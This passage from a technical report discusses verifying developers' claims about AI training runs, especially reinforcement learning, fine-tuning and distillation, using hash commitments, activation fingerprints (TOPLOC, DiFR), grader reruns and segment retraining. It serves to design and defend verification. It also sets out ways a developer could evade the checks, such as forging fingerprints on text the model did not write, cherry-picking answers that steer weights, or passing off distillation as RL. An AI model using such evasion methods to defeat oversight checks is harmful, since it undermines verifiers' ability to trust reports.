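Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure in the evaluation room. If the developer cannot supply data that match a committed hash, it fails the check outright. If the data match but the repeated calculation gives a different result, the developer may have described the work falsely, or there may have been a technical fault. If the two sides' computers disagree with each other, they release no result and the disagreement needs investigation.

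He warns that the risk of detection will deter a developer less if it can dismiss every discrepancy as a malfunction, and that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a deliberate violation. He therefore wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms and agree on a procedure for disclosing more information in stages until they can tell whether a discrepancy was accidental or deliberate. He leaves the details open and asks for advice from people with experience of verifying limits on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

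The developer could disclose information in stages that follow the technical steps. It might first disclose only that a hash failed to match, then the step and operation where the calculations diverged, and then the disputed numbers and the chip's maintenance records. Inspectors would see the training data or question staff only if these did not explain the discrepancy. Each stage would need a deadline, since a developer that can delay indefinitely can finish and use the model before anyone reaches a finding. The parties would also have to decide in advance what happens if the cause is still uncertain after the last stage. They could require the developer to retrain from the last verified checkpoint, which would remove the disputed training from the model without requiring a finding of intent.

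## Reinforcement learning and other runs that generate their own data

The tests on checkpoints suit pretraining, where the developer can assemble all the text before the first step. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes much of its own training data as training goes on. For a language model, the loop usually works like this:

1. The software picks a set of questions, and the current model writes several answers to each.
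2. A grader scores the answers. It may be a program that compares a result with the known solution or runs the model's code, or it may be another model. Many RL papers call it a verifier, although it checks the model's answers and not the developer's claims.
3. The software compares each score with the average score for the same question.
4. Gradient steps make the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely.
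5. The updated model answers the next questions.

The grader in *From Rollouts to Recipes* (2026) gives each answer a score of 1 or 0. If 4 of 16 answers to a question are correct, the average score is 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns almost nothing from the question.

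*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes such a run by the company Prime Intellect, which further trained a model with 32 billion weights on mathematics and coding problems. The model generated answers on outside contributors' computers, and a trusted cluster updated the weights. In each round, the model generated 16 answers to each of 256 problems, and the cluster used these 4,096 answers for eight gradient steps.

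Generating the answers took more than four times as much computing as the updates. *What Broke & Why* (2026) likewise reports that RL spends most of its time generating answers, which means that much of an RL run's power draw will resemble that of inference. These figures apply within an RL run and do not show what share of a frontier developer's total training is RL. A regulator would need that share from developers to know how much training the seed scheme cannot cover.

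### Why the order cannot be fixed in advance

The seed scheme of Choi and colleagues requires the complete dataset before training starts, but an RL run doesn't have a complete dataset until it ends. For example, the answers in round 100 depend on the weights after round 99, which depend on all the earlier answers.

The scheme's protection against data designed to steer the weights also fails, because an RL developer has the current weights when it produces each answer. It could generate thousands of answers, work out how each would change the weights, and declare only the ones that suit it.

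Deriving a new seed for each instalment of data is a partial remedy if the instalment has too many possible orders for a forger to search. Ten examples have only about 3.6 million orders, which a computer can try quickly, but 35 have about 10⁴⁰.

A round of 4,096 answers easily meets this condition, but the developer could still select the answers, because a new seed would only prevent reordering them later. Shuffling probably wouldn't disrupt the steering much either. The weights change only slightly in eight small steps, so a selection that pushes them in one direction would do so in almost any order.

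Before training, the developer can still commit to the starting weights, the questions, the grader, the settings and a rule for choosing questions. In INTELLECT-2, each contributor's computer had to draw its questions using a seed calculated from its address, the training step and the number of batches it had already submitted. Prime Intellect could repeat the draw and catch anyone who picked easy questions.

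The rest of each round involves three claims that a verifier can screen separately:

- The declared checkpoint wrote the answers.
- The declared grader gave the scores.
- The update used those answers and scores, and nothing else.

### Keeping a record of each round

The verifier needs records made during the run to check any of these claims. For one early batch of runs in *LocusRL* (2026), a paper on RL for competitive games, the researchers lack the original records of which examples the model used and in what order. A settings file shows that they requested ten steps, but not that the software completed them. They acknowledge that later runs cannot replace the missing records.

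The record must also include which checkpoint generated each answer. INTELLECT-2 trained on answers from weights that were at least two steps old to avoid leaving chips idle. The method in *RollVerify* (2026) pauses unfinished answers and lets the updated model continue them, so parts of the same answer can come from different checkpoints. The developer would then have to label each part with its checkpoint.

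Storing the weights from every round could become a burden. The INTELLECT-2 weights took up 62 gigabytes, so copies from 500 rounds would require 31 terabytes. The developer could instead save every tenth copy with its optimizer state, and the verifier could rebuild the ones in between by repeating the updates. The rebuilt weights would differ slightly because of hardware noise.

### Did the declared checkpoint write the answers?

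Asking the same checkpoint the same question again is an unreliable check, because small arithmetic differences can change one token, which can then change the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers.

The verifier can avoid this problem by running the checkpoint on the finished answer. This shows what the model would have calculated at each position, given the tokens the developer declared. It is also faster than generating the answer, because the chip can process all the tokens at once.

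One way to use this calculation is to compare activations, the intermediate values inside the model. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, reduce them to a compact fingerprint:

1. At every 32nd token, the party running the model takes the 128 largest activations in the last layer. Large values are less sensitive to rounding than small ones.
2. It finds a polynomial that passes through these values and submits the coefficients. This takes up 258 bytes, compared with about 262 kilobytes for all the last-layer activations over 32 tokens in a model with 8 billion weights.
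3. The verifier runs the declared model on the text and compares its own activations with the fingerprint.
4. It rejects the text if the exponents, which set the rough size of each number, differ for more than 38 of the 128 values. It also rejects the text if the remaining digits differ too much.

Honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents, even across different chips and software. Changing the prompt produced at least 67, and changing the model produced at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests.

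However, a matching fingerprint does not prove that the model generated the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that someone could write any text, run the declared model on it and submit a valid fingerprint. In RL, a developer could do this to train on forbidden exploit code and record the code as the model's own answer.

INTELLECT-2 combined the fingerprints with a check on how likely the declared model was to choose each token. If a smaller model wrote the text, many tokens should have a probability near zero. But a cheat may be able to get around this check. Karvonen and colleagues defeated a similar test, based on average probability, by changing how randomly an altered model chose its tokens.

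Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the random choices directly. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so a verifier who knows the seed can add the same noise and calculate

margin = highest total − total for the declared token

Suppose the totals are 5.2 for "cat", 5.1 for "dog" and 1.2 for "fish". If the developer declared "cat", the margin is 0. For "dog" it is 0.1, which hardware noise might explain. For "fish" it is 4.0, which is much harder to explain. In honest runs, more than 98 percent of the tokens matched exactly.

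Karvonen and colleagues also designed Activation-DiFR, a fingerprint that compresses the activations with a random projection. The table compares the three methods. Four-bit rounding stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes a model cheaper to run but slightly changes its answers.

| Method | What the developer submits besides the text | Published results | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
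| TOPLOC | About 8 bytes per token | No errors across the models, prompts and number formats tested | Accepts text that the model did not choose |
| Activation-DiFR | Less than 1 byte per token in easy cases, up to 30 in the hardest | Detects four-bit rounding from 2 tokens | Accepts text that the model did not choose |
| Token-DiFR | The seed | Detects four-bit rounding within 300 tokens and subtler changes within about 1,000 to 5,000 | Can miss the smallest changes when honest hardware varies |

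Token-DiFR is the best fit for RL because it tests whether the model produced the text. However, the developer must not choose the seeds, or it could try many and keep the answers it liked. Each answer's seed could come from a hash of the checkpoint, the question and the answer's number, which would leave the developer only 16 permissible answers to each question. The developer would also have to record the answers it discarded, since INTELLECT-2 dropped questions for which every answer had the same score and continued until it had a full batch.

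### What these checks cost

Recording fingerprints slowed answer generation in INTELLECT-2 by only about 1 percent. Prime Intellect checked random subsets of the submitted answers, typically within a minute, while a round of training took about 22 minutes. A contributor whose answer failed incurred a penalty and lost its place in the run. The checks therefore add little enough overhead to use during training, but the evidence that they catch cheats comes mainly from the separate tests of TOPLOC.

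Karvonen and colleagues cite a three- to fivefold speedup for processing a finished text all at once, compared with generating it. At that rate, checking 1 percent of the answers takes 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the chip time needed to generate them all. Jaghouar and colleagues put the speedup at up to a hundredfold. The figures may differ because the speedup depends on how efficiently the chips generate text.

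Suppose 1 percent of the declared answers came from somewhere else. As with training segments, the verifier needs 299 random checks for a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one of them. If the answers average 4,000 tokens, the checks cover about 1.2 million tokens. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, so the whole check would cost a few dollars. One answer of this length should be enough to expose copied text, since the tests detected a wrong seed within 100 to 500 tokens.

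### Checkpoints that are almost the same

The checks are less reliable at distinguishing one RL checkpoint from the next. Ong and colleagues warn that slight gradient updates are much harder to detect than a different model. The main DiFR experiments varied the number format, seed, randomness and sampling procedure, but not the stage of training.

A developer gains little from using answers a few steps out of date. In a preliminary experiment for INTELLECT-2, a small model learned as well from answers up to four steps old as from fresh ones. A greater concern is that the developer could use a secretly fine-tuned copy of the model, which could write mostly normal answers and differ from the declared checkpoint at only a few tokens.

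Honest developers can also fail the checks. *What Broke & Why* warns that some of the methods they use to speed up generation change the distribution of the model's answers. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Karvonen and colleagues outlined a check for speculative decoding but did not test it. A developer would need to declare such methods in the transcript so that the verifier could adjust its threshold to allow for them.

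### Did the declared grader give the scores?

INTELLECT-2 did less to check the scores. Contributors' computers ran the model's code, and the scores they reported only had to fall within set limits, so a contributor who changed a 0 to a 1 would have passed the checks.

A verifier can do better by rerunning the declared grader on a random sample. Checking a mathematical result or running a few tests on a program takes little compute. The verifier can also recalculate any adjustments to the score. INTELLECT-2, for example, deducted 0.0003 points for each token an answer was above or below its target length, so an answer 1,000 tokens too short lost 0.3 points.

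If the grader is another model, the verifier can run it on the recorded answers and compare the scores, allowing for hardware noise. Human judgements are harder to verify, since two honest people may disagree. The verifier could ask other people to score a sample, but only a consistent difference would be suspicious.

### Did the update use those answers and scores?

INTELLECT-2 does not show how to check the update, because Prime Intellect trusted the machines that performed it. A regulator has to check the update because the developer controls the machines that perform it.

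Segment retraining can check the updates in a reinforcement learning run if the verifier uses the recorded answers and scores instead of generating new ones. Updates took about a fifth of the computing in INTELLECT-2. With that split, repeating the updates in one of 200 equal segments would take about 0.1 percent of the run's computing, compared with 0.5 percent in pretraining. Repeating them in 14 segments would take about 1.4 percent.

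The transcript has to record exactly how the software uses each answer. In *From Rollouts to Recipes*, the software sends each question to one of four queues, depending on how often the model answers it correctly and how confident it is. Three queues each use a different training method, and the fourth skips the question. The verifier could not repeat the update without knowing this rule.

The memorization tests would need changes before a verifier could use them to choose segments. They rely on training making an example more likely, but RL makes below-average answers less likely. A verifier could instead check whether the better of the 16 answers to the same question gained probability relative to the others between two checkpoints. The main experiments by Choi and colleagues cover only pretraining, so this version would need separate experiments.

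Jumps in the weights may also be less informative in RL. In preliminary runs for INTELLECT-2, gradients tended to grow during training, especially in larger models, and spikes sometimes led to collapse. A verifier would therefore need data from honest RL runs to set its thresholds.

### Fine-tuning

The seed scheme can work for ordinary fine-tuning because the developer trains an existing model on a set of examples fixed in advance. But the starting weights come from an earlier run instead of being random, so the verifier must confirm that they match that run's final weights, and the result is only as reliable as the check on that run. Low-rank adaptation leaves the original weights unchanged, so the verifier can compare hashes of those weights before and after training.

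Fine-tuning datasets are often small. A 1 percent sample of a 10,000-example segment has only 100 examples, so an honestly reported segment with a weak memorization signal could easily fail the data-order test. A 10 percent sample would be safer. By the formula for the pretraining screen, the tests would then take about 13 percent as much compute as the fine-tuning run, which may still be a small amount.

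Small changes to the weights are harder to check because the checkpoint tests can fail to detect them, and a short fine-tuning run may consist almost entirely of such changes. In the fine-tuning experiments by Su and colleagues, the memorization score did not detect a deliberate manipulation, and retraining detected it only when the segments were short. A verifier of fine-tuning should therefore rely more on retraining short segments, which takes little compute because the whole run is small.

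### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher writes all its answers before training starts, the developer can commit to them as it would to any other dataset. The checkpoint tests can then be used to check whether the student trained on those answers, although the main experiments by Choi and colleagues did not include distillation.

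None of those tests can identify which model wrote the answers. Token-DiFR could, if the verifier has the teacher's weights and the seeds. When the teacher is another company's closed model, the verifier would need that company to run the check. A developer could also disguise distillation as RL by recording a stronger model's answers as the student's own. Token-DiFR should detect this without access to the teacher, because the verifier only has to show that the declared student would not have chosen those tokens.
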